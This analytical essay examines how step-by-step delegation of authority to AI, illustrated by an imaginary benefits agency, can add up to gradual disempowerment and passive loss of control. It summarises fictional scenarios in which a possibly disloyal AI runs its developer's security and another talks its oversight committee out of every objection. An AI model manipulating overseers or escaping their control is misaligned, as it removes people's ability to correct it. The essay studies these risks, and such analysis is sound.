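# Delegating to AI step by step without choosing where to stop

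## What it means to delegate to AI step by step, and what critics say is missing

Graduated delegation means giving an AI system more authority in steps as it builds a record. An organisation starts the system on work that people check closely. If the results hold up, the organisation lets the system do more with less checking, then uses the results from that period as evidence for the next extension. Employers treat new staff similarly. Anthropic draws on that comparison in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave. The company leaves Claude room for judgement partly because people give the same room to experienced senior professionals. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on AI and human autonomy, predicts that people across society will hand over more decisions as AI systems perform better.

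Delegating to AI step by step is attractive because nobody has to settle in advance how much authority AI should end up with. Each step is a grant of authority, after which an AI system may make, or in effect makes, a class of decisions that people made before. Each grant needs only a local justification, which compares it with the situation just before it. Critics object that the method never requires anyone to decide whether to accept the cumulative handover, which is the total decision authority that AI systems hold after all the steps so far.

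### A benefits agency in five steps

An imaginary agency that decides claims for disability benefit will serve as the example throughout. Its AI system climbs five rungs.

1. **Drafting.** A caseworker reads the file and settles the outcome. The AI writes the draft decision.
2. **Recommending.** The AI reads the file first and proposes to grant or refuse the claim, with reasons. The caseworker decides.
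3. **Deciding with a human signature.** The AI settles the outcome, and an official signs each decision before it goes out.
4. **Deciding with sampled checks.** Decisions take effect without a signature. Officials re-examine one in fifty afterwards.
5. **Setting the rules.** The AI writes the guidance on what evidence counts as proof of disability, and on how many decisions officials should sample.

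The agency has a decent reason for every step. The AI's drafts needed few corrections, so the agency asked it for recommendations. Caseworkers accepted nearly all of those, so a signature seemed enough. The people signing then reversed almost nothing while claimants waited weeks for them, so the agency switched to checking samples. The samples turned up fewer errors than the old manual process had, and by then the AI had seen more cases than anyone at the agency, so it was the natural choice to write the guidance. Each reason is based only on the step before it, and none compares the agency after the fifth step with the agency before the first.

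The record itself also has a weakness. When caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation, it is impossible to tell from the acceptance rate alone whether the recommendations are very good or the caseworkers have stopped reading the files.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have terms for what happens at the middle steps of delegation. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over the board but barely influence it, and top executives often rubber-stamp projects their divisions propose.

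Their model explains why a sensible boss would let this happen. A boss and a subordinate have to pick one project from several. By spending effort, the boss learns which project is best for her with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns the payoffs with probability *e*. If the boss knows, she picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because a blind choice of her own could be much worse. His favourite is worth a fraction α of *B* to her on average, where α measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is therefore

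*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − the cost of her effort.

She adds effort until the burden of one more unit of *E* equals its benefit, (1 − α*e*)·*B*. That benefit shrinks as the subordinate becomes more capable (higher *e*) or more aligned with her (higher α), so she checks him less. His choice prevails in a share (1 − *E*)·*e* of cases.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. If the marginal cost of checking is *E·B*, her best *E* is 1 − α*e*. With α at 0.8 and *e* at 0.5, she informs herself in 60% of cases and the subordinate's choice prevails in 20%. With both at 0.95 and her right to overrule him unchanged, she informs herself in about 10% of cases and his choice prevails in about 86%.

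The model fits AI loosely in places. Its subordinate is an employee with private interests who shows more initiative when his boss interferes less, and the calculation above ignores that response. The gap in information does carry over. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, explicitly applies the idea to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

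On the agency's ladder, real authority starts to move at the second rung and has passed to the AI by the third. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that speed this up, and a caseworker with a backlog faces both. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how AI agents should hand tasks to one another and to people, warns that overseers who are asked to verify too much may come to approve requests by rule of thumb. It also warns against the "moral crumple zone", in which a human expert without meaningful control is kept in the chain only to absorb liability, a position close to that of the official at the third rung.

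Formal authority moves later, at the fourth rung, where the AI's output is the decision and the agency keeps a right to reverse it afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Because reversal is burdensome, the boss uses it only when the loss from a bad decision is large. For the agency, reopening a claim means recovering money already paid or fighting an appeal, so small errors will tend to go uncorrected.

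| Rung | Formal authority | Real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Caseworker | Caseworker |
| Recommending | Caseworker | Shifts to the AI as caseloads grow |
| Human signature | Official who signs | AI |
| Sampled checks | AI, subject to reversal | AI |
| Setting the rules | AI, now over the rules too | AI, now over the rules too |

If the agency's director signs the new guidance at the fifth rung, she keeps formal authority over the rules and the AI has only real authority, meaning effective control over them. Whether or not she signs, the AI gained real authority before any formal authority, and no document records when.

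Some of it may also have left the agency altogether. Park ran decision scenarios on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model towards chosen values. After that training, Llama was much less able to reverse a recommendation when the context justified doing so, and its implied ranking of stakeholders shifted. The evidence for the commercial models is indirect, because outsiders can't test the untuned versions. Still, an agency that follows its AI's recommendations may be following priorities that a vendor set and the agency can't inspect or renegotiate.

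### Trust handoff and decision handoff

*Types of Handoff to AIs* defines a second pair of terms. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, posted it as a draft for comment. Decision handoff means that AI systems make the important decisions in practice, even if people still sign them. Trust handoff means that AI systems could seriously harm or overrule people if they chose to, so people depend on them not to.

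The draft explains decision handoff with a child king and his Grand Vizier. The king has formal authority, since his word is law and nobody would overrule him. But the Vizier has real authority, so an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the Vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's.

Both handoffs come in small and large versions. A programmer who accepts whatever code an AI suggests has made a small decision handoff. The draft takes its large examples from AI 2027, which is fiction written as a forecast. In September 2027 of that story, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 help run their own developer's network security and are assigned to design their successor. If Agent-4 is disloyal, the developer has already lost, so trust handoff has happened, though people still argue and give orders. Decision handoff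 comes in July 2028 of a more hopeful branch, when an obedient system negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. Its oversight committee doesn't object, because the system has patiently persuaded the committee to drop every earlier objection.

At the benefits agency, decision handoff on a small scale happens at the signature rung. Trust handoff depends more on the quality of the checks than on the rung. If reviewers recognise every error they look at, a one-in-fifty sample would almost certainly expose an AI that wrongly refused 500 claims, but it would miss all the errors about four times in five if the AI wrongly refused only ten. So the agency is trusting its AI not to commit small abuses well before it is trusting it not to commit large ones.

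The distinction matters because the two conditions call for different assurances. The draft compares choosing an AI to a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and willing to leave if dismissed, yet could still take the organisation in a direction the board never wanted because she weighs risks differently. Evidence that a system will not betray anyone therefore does not show that it should decide everything. The group expects leaders to hand off trust too early and decisions too late, keeping a "human in the loop" long after that person only slows things down. On that view, the agency's signature rung might be abolished, though many critics of delegation would conclude nearly the opposite.

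One commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* found its terms imprecise. The commenter argued that a company's employees could together ruin it if they decided to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed off trust to them. After this comparison, the person who replied admitted being somewhat dissatisfied with the wording. The terms look weak as definitions of an event, but they work better as descriptions of a condition an organisation can be in to varying degrees. The commenter also doubted that anyone will ever make a choice that feels like handing off trust, and this is a large part of what critics of graduated delegation allege.

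### Passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, discusses this kind of delegation under "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose choices are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop overseeing because they trust the results and nobody requires them to check. The report distinguishes this from "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. It points to automation bias, the well-documented tendency to go along with an automated recommendation, and to competition, which can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

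Researchers have studied the passive kind much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) limits its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and distinguishes them from passive ones in a footnote. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on the evidence, but they excluded passive and delegated pathways. Their finding concerns systems that seek power and resist correction, so it isn't evidence for or against the worry about the benefits agency.

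That worry applies even to AI that isn't very advanced. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that individuals and groups can gradually lose control to systems far below superintelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also includes gradual, systemic change among the routes to loss of control, a possibility often called gradual disempowerment.

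### The critique in five premises

Different writers put the case against graduated delegation differently, and few state all of it. Set out in full, it has five premises.

1. Each grant of authority has a sound local justification.
2. The cumulative handover differs in kind from the grants that compose it.
3. Each grant makes further grants likelier and reversal harder.
4. Nothing in the process marks a place to stop.
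5. Nobody decides the total.

If all five conditions hold, people can make choices that are each sensible and still end up with a division of authority between themselves and AI that no one chose. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile. The Vizier may be loyal, and the agency's system may do exactly what its operators ask. A hostile system would make the outcome worse, and its hostility would matter most under trust handoff.

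A reader can accept some of the premises and reject others. Premise 1 has support even from writers who are alarmed about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes people losing their abilities through many small delegations that each look rational in isolation. Someone who thinks competition is already forcing reckless delegations would reject Premise 1. The remedy would then be ordinary scrutiny of each delegation, without a theory of how much total delegation is acceptable.

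Premise 2 is the most philosophical. A defender of the agency can say that a hundred thousand well-decided claims are nothing more than that, however many steps led there. The critic answers that the early grants of authority changed how the agency processes claims, but all the grants together changed who determines what disability means.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim that may be true of some organisations and not others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a society that gradually yields decisions to automated systems until those systems become indispensable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that an organisation can keep its legal authority and still find it difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. But it denies that this is inevitable, and names independent fallback systems, retained human expertise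 and rehearsed transitions as ways to limit the disruption that intervening would cause. If an agency's staff still decided one claim in twenty by hand, premise 3 would be considerably weaker, but the other four premises would not be affected.

Premise 4 follows from the form of a local justification, which compares each grant only with the situation just before it and so never measures the distance from the start. An agency could add a separate limit, such as a statute that reserves every refusal to a human official. That limit would be an endpoint, a final division of authority at which delegation should stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some AI researchers had argued by January 2025 that humanity should instead cede control to superior AI systems. The dispute was still open in 2026.

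The agency's director could object to premise 5 that she approved every grant of authority and therefore approved the total. The critics answer that she never saw the total. Even if they are right, a division of authority that nobody chose might serve claimants well. The critics therefore have two complaints of different strength. The first, that the total is likely to be bad, depends heavily on premises 2 and 3. The second is that a change of this size needs somebody's consent even if it turns out well, so an error rate of zero at the fifth rung would not answer it.

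## How justified steps can add up to a result nobody would have approved

The agency's director can defend the result by simple addition. If each of twenty steps leaves the agency one unit better off, all twenty leave it twenty units better off, whether or not anyone looked at the total. A critic who accepts that each grant of authority was justified on its own therefore has to explain why this addition is wrong.

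Step-by-step delegation goes wrong if reviewers ignore how a new grant of authority combines with earlier ones, if the harms fall on people outside the reviewing organisation, or if the standard for "better off" changes along the way. Better reviewing can fix the first problem, but it does much less about the other two.

### Grants that interact

As an invented example, suppose an agency can grant its AI system authority over up to twenty classes of decision. Each grant is worth 2 units a year. A serious failure would lose 200 units, and the yearly chance of one is 0.1% times the square of the number of grants the system holds. A reviewer who assesses each grant as if it were the only one sees a gain of 2 units against an expected loss of 0.2, and so approves all twenty. Together, the twenty grants bring in 40 units a year but carry an expected loss of 80.

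| Grants held | Yearly gain | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Net value | Expected loss added by the latest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5% | 5 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 12 | 3.6% | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 10% | 20 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 40% | 80 | −40 | 7.8 |

Squaring the number of grants means that each pair of grants adds risk. Each grant adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of failure on its own, and each pair adds another 0.2. Five grants form only ten pairs, but twenty form 190, and those pairs account for 38 of the 40 percentage points. If pairs added nothing, twenty grants would carry a 2% chance of failure and an expected loss of 4, and the agency would be right to make them all. The case against making all twenty therefore depends heavily on whether real grants interact.

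At the benefits agency, individually justified steps would plausibly add up to a result nobody would have approved. Suppose the AI misreads psychiatric reports. While caseworkers decide claims, some of them notice. When the AI decides claims and officials only check samples, they still find some of the errors. But once the AI also writes the guidance on what counts as proof, officials check its decisions against guidance that contains the same misreading, so the samples no longer reveal the errors. Giving the AI authority over either decisions or guidance is tolerable while people keep control of the other, but the agency has given it both.

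Several writers think society as a whole works like this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a non-linear risk involving many agents, in which minor disruptions weaken resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. It draws partly on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" account of AI risk. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises Kasirzadeh's main scenario, in which manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and infringements of rights slowly converge until society collapses. These accounts explain how small harms could compound, but they don't establish how fast, and the twenty-grant example has a very different result if the interaction is weak.

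A defender of graduated delegation can use the same numbers to reply that a local justification is enough. A reviewer who asks how much the sixth grant adds to the risk the agency already runs gets 2.2, compares it with a gain of 2, and refuses. She stops at five grants, the best possible number, without having chosen an endpoint or formed any opinion about how much authority AI should hold. The reviewer who approved everything didn't really have a local justification, because she assessed each grant as if the agency had made no others.

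The reply is correct, and it weakens the claim that nothing in the process marks a place to stop, but it is hard to apply in practice. The sixth grant raises the yearly chance of failure from 2.5% to 3.6%, and telling those rates apart by experience would take thousands of years of agency records. If many agencies each added one grant a year, about 95% of them would reach the decision on the sixth without having had a failure. About two-thirds would still have had none after their tenth year, when holding ten grants has no net benefit. An agency that extends authority because the last extension went well will therefore usually go past five grants.

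So the careful reviewer can't rely on the track record. She has to work out which existing checks the new grant would disable, and which systems would fail together because they share a model or data source. She also has to know about all the other grants, and in a large organisation twenty different managers may have made them.

### Costs that fall on other people

The same twenty grants could instead be split among twenty firms that all know the risk exactly. Each firm makes one grant and keeps the 2 units it earns, but a failure hurts all the firms equally, so each bears 10 of the 200 units lost. The last firm to decide adds 7.8 units of expected loss but bears only 0.39 units itself, so it goes ahead, as every firm before it did. Each firm ends up with a gain of 2 units and an expected loss of 4.

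No firm can escape the loss by withdrawing alone, because it would give up its 2 units and still face an expected loss of about 3.6 from the other nineteen. A single owner of all twenty firms would have stopped at five. The reviewers calculated correctly, and the result is still bad for everyone, including them.

The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar but milder problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, but they ran in all weathers. Travellers drove, flew or took the bus in good weather and used the train only in bad weather. Fares didn't cover the service's costs, and the railway closed the line in May 1959, to commuters' dismay, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016).

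No traveller had made a mistake. One trip by car made almost no difference to the railway's accounts, so there was little sense in taking a slow train in June to keep the service running in January. But the railway decided the future of the whole service by adding up these small choices. Kahn objected to "the narrowness of the contexts in which [the consumer] exercises his sovereignty". People could choose between a train and a bus on a given day, but nobody asked them whether the town should keep its railway.

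Kahn suggested testing whether closing the line was a mistake by asking each resident how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledges came to more than people had been spending on fares, the market had failed to reflect something they valued. Closing the line would have been a mistake only if the pledges also covered the railway's costs. Kahn's evidence that the pledges would have exceeded fares was that he thought he would have paid more himself. The example therefore shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how large it is.

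A bank's customers could end up in the position of Ithaca's travellers. Each prefers the AI adviser for ordinary business because it answers at once, but would like a human one for a disputed mortgage. If the human advisers have work only when something has gone wrong, the bank may decide it can't afford to keep them. Hundreds of thousands of separate choices to use the AI would then have led to a bank without human advisers, which no customer chose.

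The pattern is also common outside commerce. Odum's *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982) applied Kahn's idea to the environment. Almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 because owners converted hundreds of small tracts to other uses, one at a time. Nobody had planned to lose half the marshes, and the public might well have voted to keep them. Odum's ideal was a system of nested levels of decision, in which public bodies above the individual handle what individuals can't see or control.

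Other economists distrust that remedy. The Adam Smith Institute's *What’s wrong with economics* argues that local decisions can be very rational and far more efficient than central ones, because people on the spot gather and use information about their own conditions. That is a good reason to let the benefits agency's staff, rather than a national board, judge which claims its AI handles well. But local knowledge doesn't solve the problem of the twenty firms, which already know all there is to know about the risk and go ahead because most of the loss would fall on others.

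Competition increases what a firm loses by holding back. The twenty firms lose only the value of the grant, but a real firm may lose its customers too. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes the process in a passage on "erosion of control". AI systems begin by writing emails and handling administrative tasks, then go on to run complex projects, supervise departments and manage supply chains too large for any person. Once some companies operate at that speed, the others need more AI just to keep up. Managers who try to oversee it all find that commerce now moves faster than they can follow, and replacing them comes to seem inevitable. Armies face similar pressure, since a force without automation would be outmatched by one that had it. The paper concludes that control passes to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

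They present this argument as a forecast, without measurements, and it is much stronger in some settings than in others. Claimants can't switch to a rival benefits agency, so the pressure on the agency comes from budgets and backlogs. Competing firms can sometimes escape the pressure through a rule that binds them all. For example, if the law makes every haulier rest its drivers, none loses business to competitors by doing so. Rival states have no authority above them to impose such a rule, so the argument is strongest for armies and for companies competing across borders.

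### A comparison point that moves

Justified steps can also add up to a bad result when reviewers count every effect on everyone. Imagine that the benefits agency tracks the share of claimants who can get a person to reconsider their case. Its managers demand an explanation if that share falls by more than 5% in a year. New grants of authority to the AI reduce it by 3% a year, so the managers never demand an explanation, and after twenty years the share is 54% of its original level.

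The managers measured accurately every time, but comparing each year only with the one before was a mistake, because a limit on yearly change does not limit the total change. *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (Diamond, 2003) treats this kind of failure, in which a group does not perceive a problem that has already arrived, as distinct from failing to foresee one.

The agency can remedy this easily by keeping the first year's figure and comparing every later year with it. (The self-torturer puzzle in philosophy is harder, because its steps seem too small to matter even to someone who remembers the start.) But an old figure helps only while people still care about what it measures. After twenty years, many claimants will never have dealt with a human official. They may not see why anyone would want one, and may think the old arrangement was slow and arbitrary. The agency has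 taken something important away from them by the first year's standards, but not by their own. It isn't obvious whose standards should count, since some changes of this sort are progress.

This version of the problem should worry critics of delegation most. If the grants change what people want, their later approval is poor evidence that the grants were good for them.

### Gradual disempowerment

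*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how this could happen to a whole civilisation. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future even if no AI system seeks power and each one does what its operators ask. It starts by asking why economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have.

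Economies, states and cultures tend to serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems have always needed human labour and thought to work, and so have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. That need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

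The economy produces what people want largely because people do most of the work and hold much of the money. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all want to earn a living, and he can pay for it because he earns one too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on a skilled workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that depends on a citizen army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and police sometimes refuse. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

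The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have needed people to adopt them and pass them on. Many harmful ones have spread anyway, but there was a limit to the damage, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it would tend to disappear with them.

AI could remove the need for people in all of these places. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated work. An AI that can do nearly any cognitive task leaves them no such work to move to. If it does most of the work, wages stop being people's main source of income, and their preferences have less effect on what the economy produces. Tax revenue then comes increasingly from AI profits, and governments can automate their police and much of their administration. AI systems also write, recommend and respond to a growing share of what people read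 and watch, and an idea that spreads mainly among AI systems can keep spreading even if the people it harms don't survive.

Local incentives drive each of these changes. Companies that keep strict human oversight fall behind companies that don't. Employers must pay human workers a minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. Firms and individuals may also stop investing in human skills once they expect a task to be automated, which makes automation even more attractive.

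Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever, through investments or government payments, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some respects more vibrant than before but marginal within modern states. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure basic necessities, because AI-run industries outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because output grows, crime may fall and public services may improve, so the usual measures look better from year to year.

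Kulveit and colleagues doubt that each of the three domains will restrain the others, as governments do when they regulate markets, because influence can flow in any direction and for any purpose. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its economic power to shape government policy and public attitudes. Attempts to fix the problem in one domain can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If the state also regulates AI-generated culture to protect them, it gains power over what they read about the state.

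This is the interaction from the twenty-grant example on a far larger scale. Automating the economy is less dangerous while governments still need their citizens, and automating government is less dangerous while citizens still have economic power. Competition drives both at once, which weakens both protections. The standard people use to judge each step also changes, because culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them, as Kulveit and colleagues point out.

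Parts of the paper's argument are older. The paper quotes Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), which predicts a slow catastrophe as machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure. It also quotes a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), in which companies automate to work faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies, until they form a "production web" with no incentive to look after human beings. The paper's main contribution is explaining why institutions served people in the first place, so readers know what to watch.

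They propose tracking it directly, with measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Such records would at least let people compare the present with the starting point. They are less hopeful about legal limits on AI's influence, because people are more tempted to evade a limit the more value it sacrifices, and countries that adopt limits may lose ground to countries that don't. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

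The paper is mainly a chain of reasoning with historical illustrations, and it doesn't estimate how likely the outcome is. The illustrations also have exceptions. Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, although it already had strong democratic institutions. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments look after them fairly well, largely because they vote. Deliberate control, such as voting, can evidently provide some of the protection that Kulveit and colleagues attribute to economic need. They could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's labour, and no historical case shows what happens when that dependence ends too.

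### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asks when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances, and notes how cheaply people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek. He adds that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies rarely unite that way. He sees no real argument that a critical mass of AI systems would collude against humans, and thinks Chinese and American systems are particularly unlikely to do so.

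The point about collusion doesn't rebut Kulveit and colleagues, who say that disempowerment needs no coordination among AI systems. The twenty firms likewise reach their bad result without communicating. Decentralisation makes their problem worse, because a single owner would have stopped at five grants. It is a much better defence against the danger that a small group of people will use AI to rule everyone else.

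Cowen's arguments about ownership and the lone individual are stronger. If people own the AI companies, they receive the profits and can go on buying what they want. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But that was relative disempowerment, and many people would accept a future in which humanity did as well as the Victorian gentry. The lone individual is a harder case for either side to use. As Cowen says, he does well today despite being powerless, but he lives among people like him whose work and cooperation the economy and the state still need.

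Cowen's opening question also leads to a separate objection, which accepts the mechanism but disputes its starting point. Kulveit and colleagues begin from the claim that societal systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want. Someone who thinks that governments already serve a minority, or that the public has already lost much of its ability to notice and correct failures, will find that claim too optimistic. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) gave that view some support. They examined 1,779 American policy issues and found that ordinary citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Later critics replied that ordinary citizens and economic elites agree on most issues, so ordinary citizens still get much of what they want.

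If the objection is right, the predicted outcome is worse and the diagnosis is less certain. Weakened institutions would hand over authority faster and notice less. But they might have declined even without AI, in which case limits on delegation would solve only part of the problem. It would also be harder to correct for a moving comparison point, because measurements that start now would use an already damaged society as the benchmark.

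Chin, Chiodo and colleagues offer a more hopeful view in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They observe that people can have it at some levels and lack it at others, so losing control at a lower, less important level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A director who no longer decides individual claims may still control whether disabled people get the support the law promises them.

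On their account, to keep control at that higher level she must be able to set and revise her goals. She also needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The systems under her must have goals close enough to hers. At the benefits agency she can plausibly meet these conditions as far as the fourth rung, because officials write the rules and learn from the samples how the AI applies them. At the fifth rung the AI controls both the rules and the sampling, so she loses some of her power to set goals and some of her ability to sense what is happening.

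This gives defenders of delegation a useful principle, since giving AI authority over a hundred routine decisions may matter less than giving it authority over the means of checking them. It also means that Kulveit and colleagues need to show that control fails at the top as well as lower down. They try to do this by describing politicians who still hold office but rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and even tell them what the law is. This prediction about how politicians will behave could be wrong. But the principle is limited because, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues also stress, control is relative to *who* has it, so the director may keep control while claimants lose it.

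Jedlička criticises writers on gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He notes that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies also interpret what is happening to them, organise, quarrel and change course. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a new technology opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička therefore expects AI to bring serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, and thinks AI's course may branch or reverse.

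The criticism fairly describes what Kulveit and colleagues emphasize. They spend far more time on the forces that weaken resistance than on resistance itself. They do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička's own evidence consists of historical analogies, which he calls mainly heuristic, so he makes reversal plausible without showing that it is likely.

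Even successful resistance would stop delegation when people became angry, which may be well before or well after further delegation starts to do more harm than good. People also need something visible to resist. Claimants might protest against a law that allowed an AI system to refuse disability benefits, but they won't protest when a caseworker stops reading the files, because they can't see that happen.

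## How one grant of authority makes the next more likely

Critics of graduated delegation say that people fail to notice each grant of authority, and also that each grant makes the next more likely. They argue that an agency that takes the first step will probably go on to take steps it would have rejected at the start. This is a slippery slope argument, a kind that has a poor reputation, often deservedly, so the critics need to say exactly what they are claiming.

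### What the argument has to prove

A slippery slope argument is a case against an acceptable step on the grounds that it leads to an unacceptable one. In the logical form, accepting the first step commits a person to accepting the last, because no principle separates them. In the causal form, taking the first step makes the last more likely, whatever principles people hold. *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020), an article on argumentation, contends that only the logical form is distinctive and that the causal form is an ordinary argument from bad consequences.

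That may be right as classification, but the logical form of the argument doesn't work against the benefits agency, because a person can consistently let an AI draft letters and refuse to let it write the rules on disability. Only the causal form matters here. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003), a study of how one law leads to another, counts as a slippery slope any case where a decision someone might like materially raises the probability that *other people* will later make a decision he opposes. A sound line between the two decisions doesn't help if the people in charge later are unlikely to draw it there.

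Suppose a critic opposes AI drafting because she fears that the AI will one day hear appeals against its own decisions. That would be a sixth rung on the agency's ladder, five steps beyond drafting. If the agency has a 50% chance of taking each step once it has taken the one before, it has about a 3% chance of taking all five. If the chance is 90% at each step, the chance of all five is about 59%. If the chance starts at 50% and rises by 10 percentage points with each step, reaching 90% at the fifth, the chance of all five is about 15%.

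Even a 59% chance of reaching the sixth rung wouldn't by itself show that the agency should have refused to try AI drafting. If the ministry was planning to buy a complete system anyway, the agency might have had a 55% chance of reaching that rung without ever trying it, and refusing would have lowered the chance by only four percentage points. The critic has to show that the first step *raises* the later probabilities by enough to outweigh its benefits.

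Volokh describes several ways one decision can make the next more likely. He wrote mainly about voters, legislators and judges, and says he hadn't looked closely at administrative decisions, so we need to check whether each one applies to the agency.

### Cheaper next steps

Volokh imagines a vote on putting cameras on street lamps. One-fifth of voters want no cameras. Another fifth want cameras but no face recognition or permanent archive, and the remaining three-fifths want all three. In each group that likes cameras, three in ten voters think the cameras cost too much.

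If the public votes on cameras and face recognition together, the proposal gets 42% and fails. A proposal for cameras alone gets 56% and passes. Once the cameras are up, cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only cameras have helped bring about the outcome they like least, although nobody changed their mind about surveillance.

Something similar could easily happen at the agency. Before the AI can draft a decision, the agency has to digitise its files, connect the AI to its case system and train its staff. A later system that recommends decisions can use the same files and connection. By then the agency will also have learned from its early mistakes, which makes a larger project less risky. Volokh counts this kind of experience as lowering costs too.

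An auditor could check the accounts for this mechanism. Suppose drafting cost £4 million and adding recommendations cost another £200,000. If managers who had rejected an AI recommender as too expensive now approve it, the mechanism is probably at work. If every step needs new data, a new contract and new legal clearance, it isn't. The agency could also deliberately raise the cost of the next step by buying a drafting tool that can't produce recommendations, much as Volokh's town could buy cameras that don't work with face recognition.

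### Middle positions that are hard to hold

Some steps lead to the next because few people want to stop there. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, part of a serialised version of Volokh's article, points out that an intermediate position may be untenable because it is burdensome to run. The agency's signature step is a good example, since claimants wait weeks for a signature that almost never changes anything.

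Imagine that nine managers decide how much authority the AI gets, and that any change needs six votes.

| Managers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | AI decides, officials check samples | AI decides, official signs | Caseworker decides |
| 2 | Caseworker decides | AI decides, officials check samples | AI decides, official signs |
| 2 | AI decides, official signs | Caseworker decides | AI decides, officials check samples |
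| 1 | Caseworker decides | AI decides, official signs | AI decides, officials check samples |

A proposal to go straight from caseworkers to sampled checks gets four votes and fails. A proposal to move from caseworkers to signatures gets six and passes. A later proposal to replace signatures with sampled checks also gets six. Two of those votes come from managers who would have preferred to keep the caseworkers, but who think an openly automated decision is better than a signature from somebody who hasn't read the file. A proposal to go back to caseworkers would then get only five votes, too few to pass.

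Some people like both extremes better than the middle, a pattern Volokh calls multi-peaked preferences. In one of his examples, some voters would rather keep marijuana legal, but if the state bans it they want strict enforcement, because they dislike seeing people flout the law. The agency can find out whether it has this problem by asking managers to rank all the arrangements before the first vote. If hardly anyone ranks the signature last, a coalition that likes it can probably defend it.

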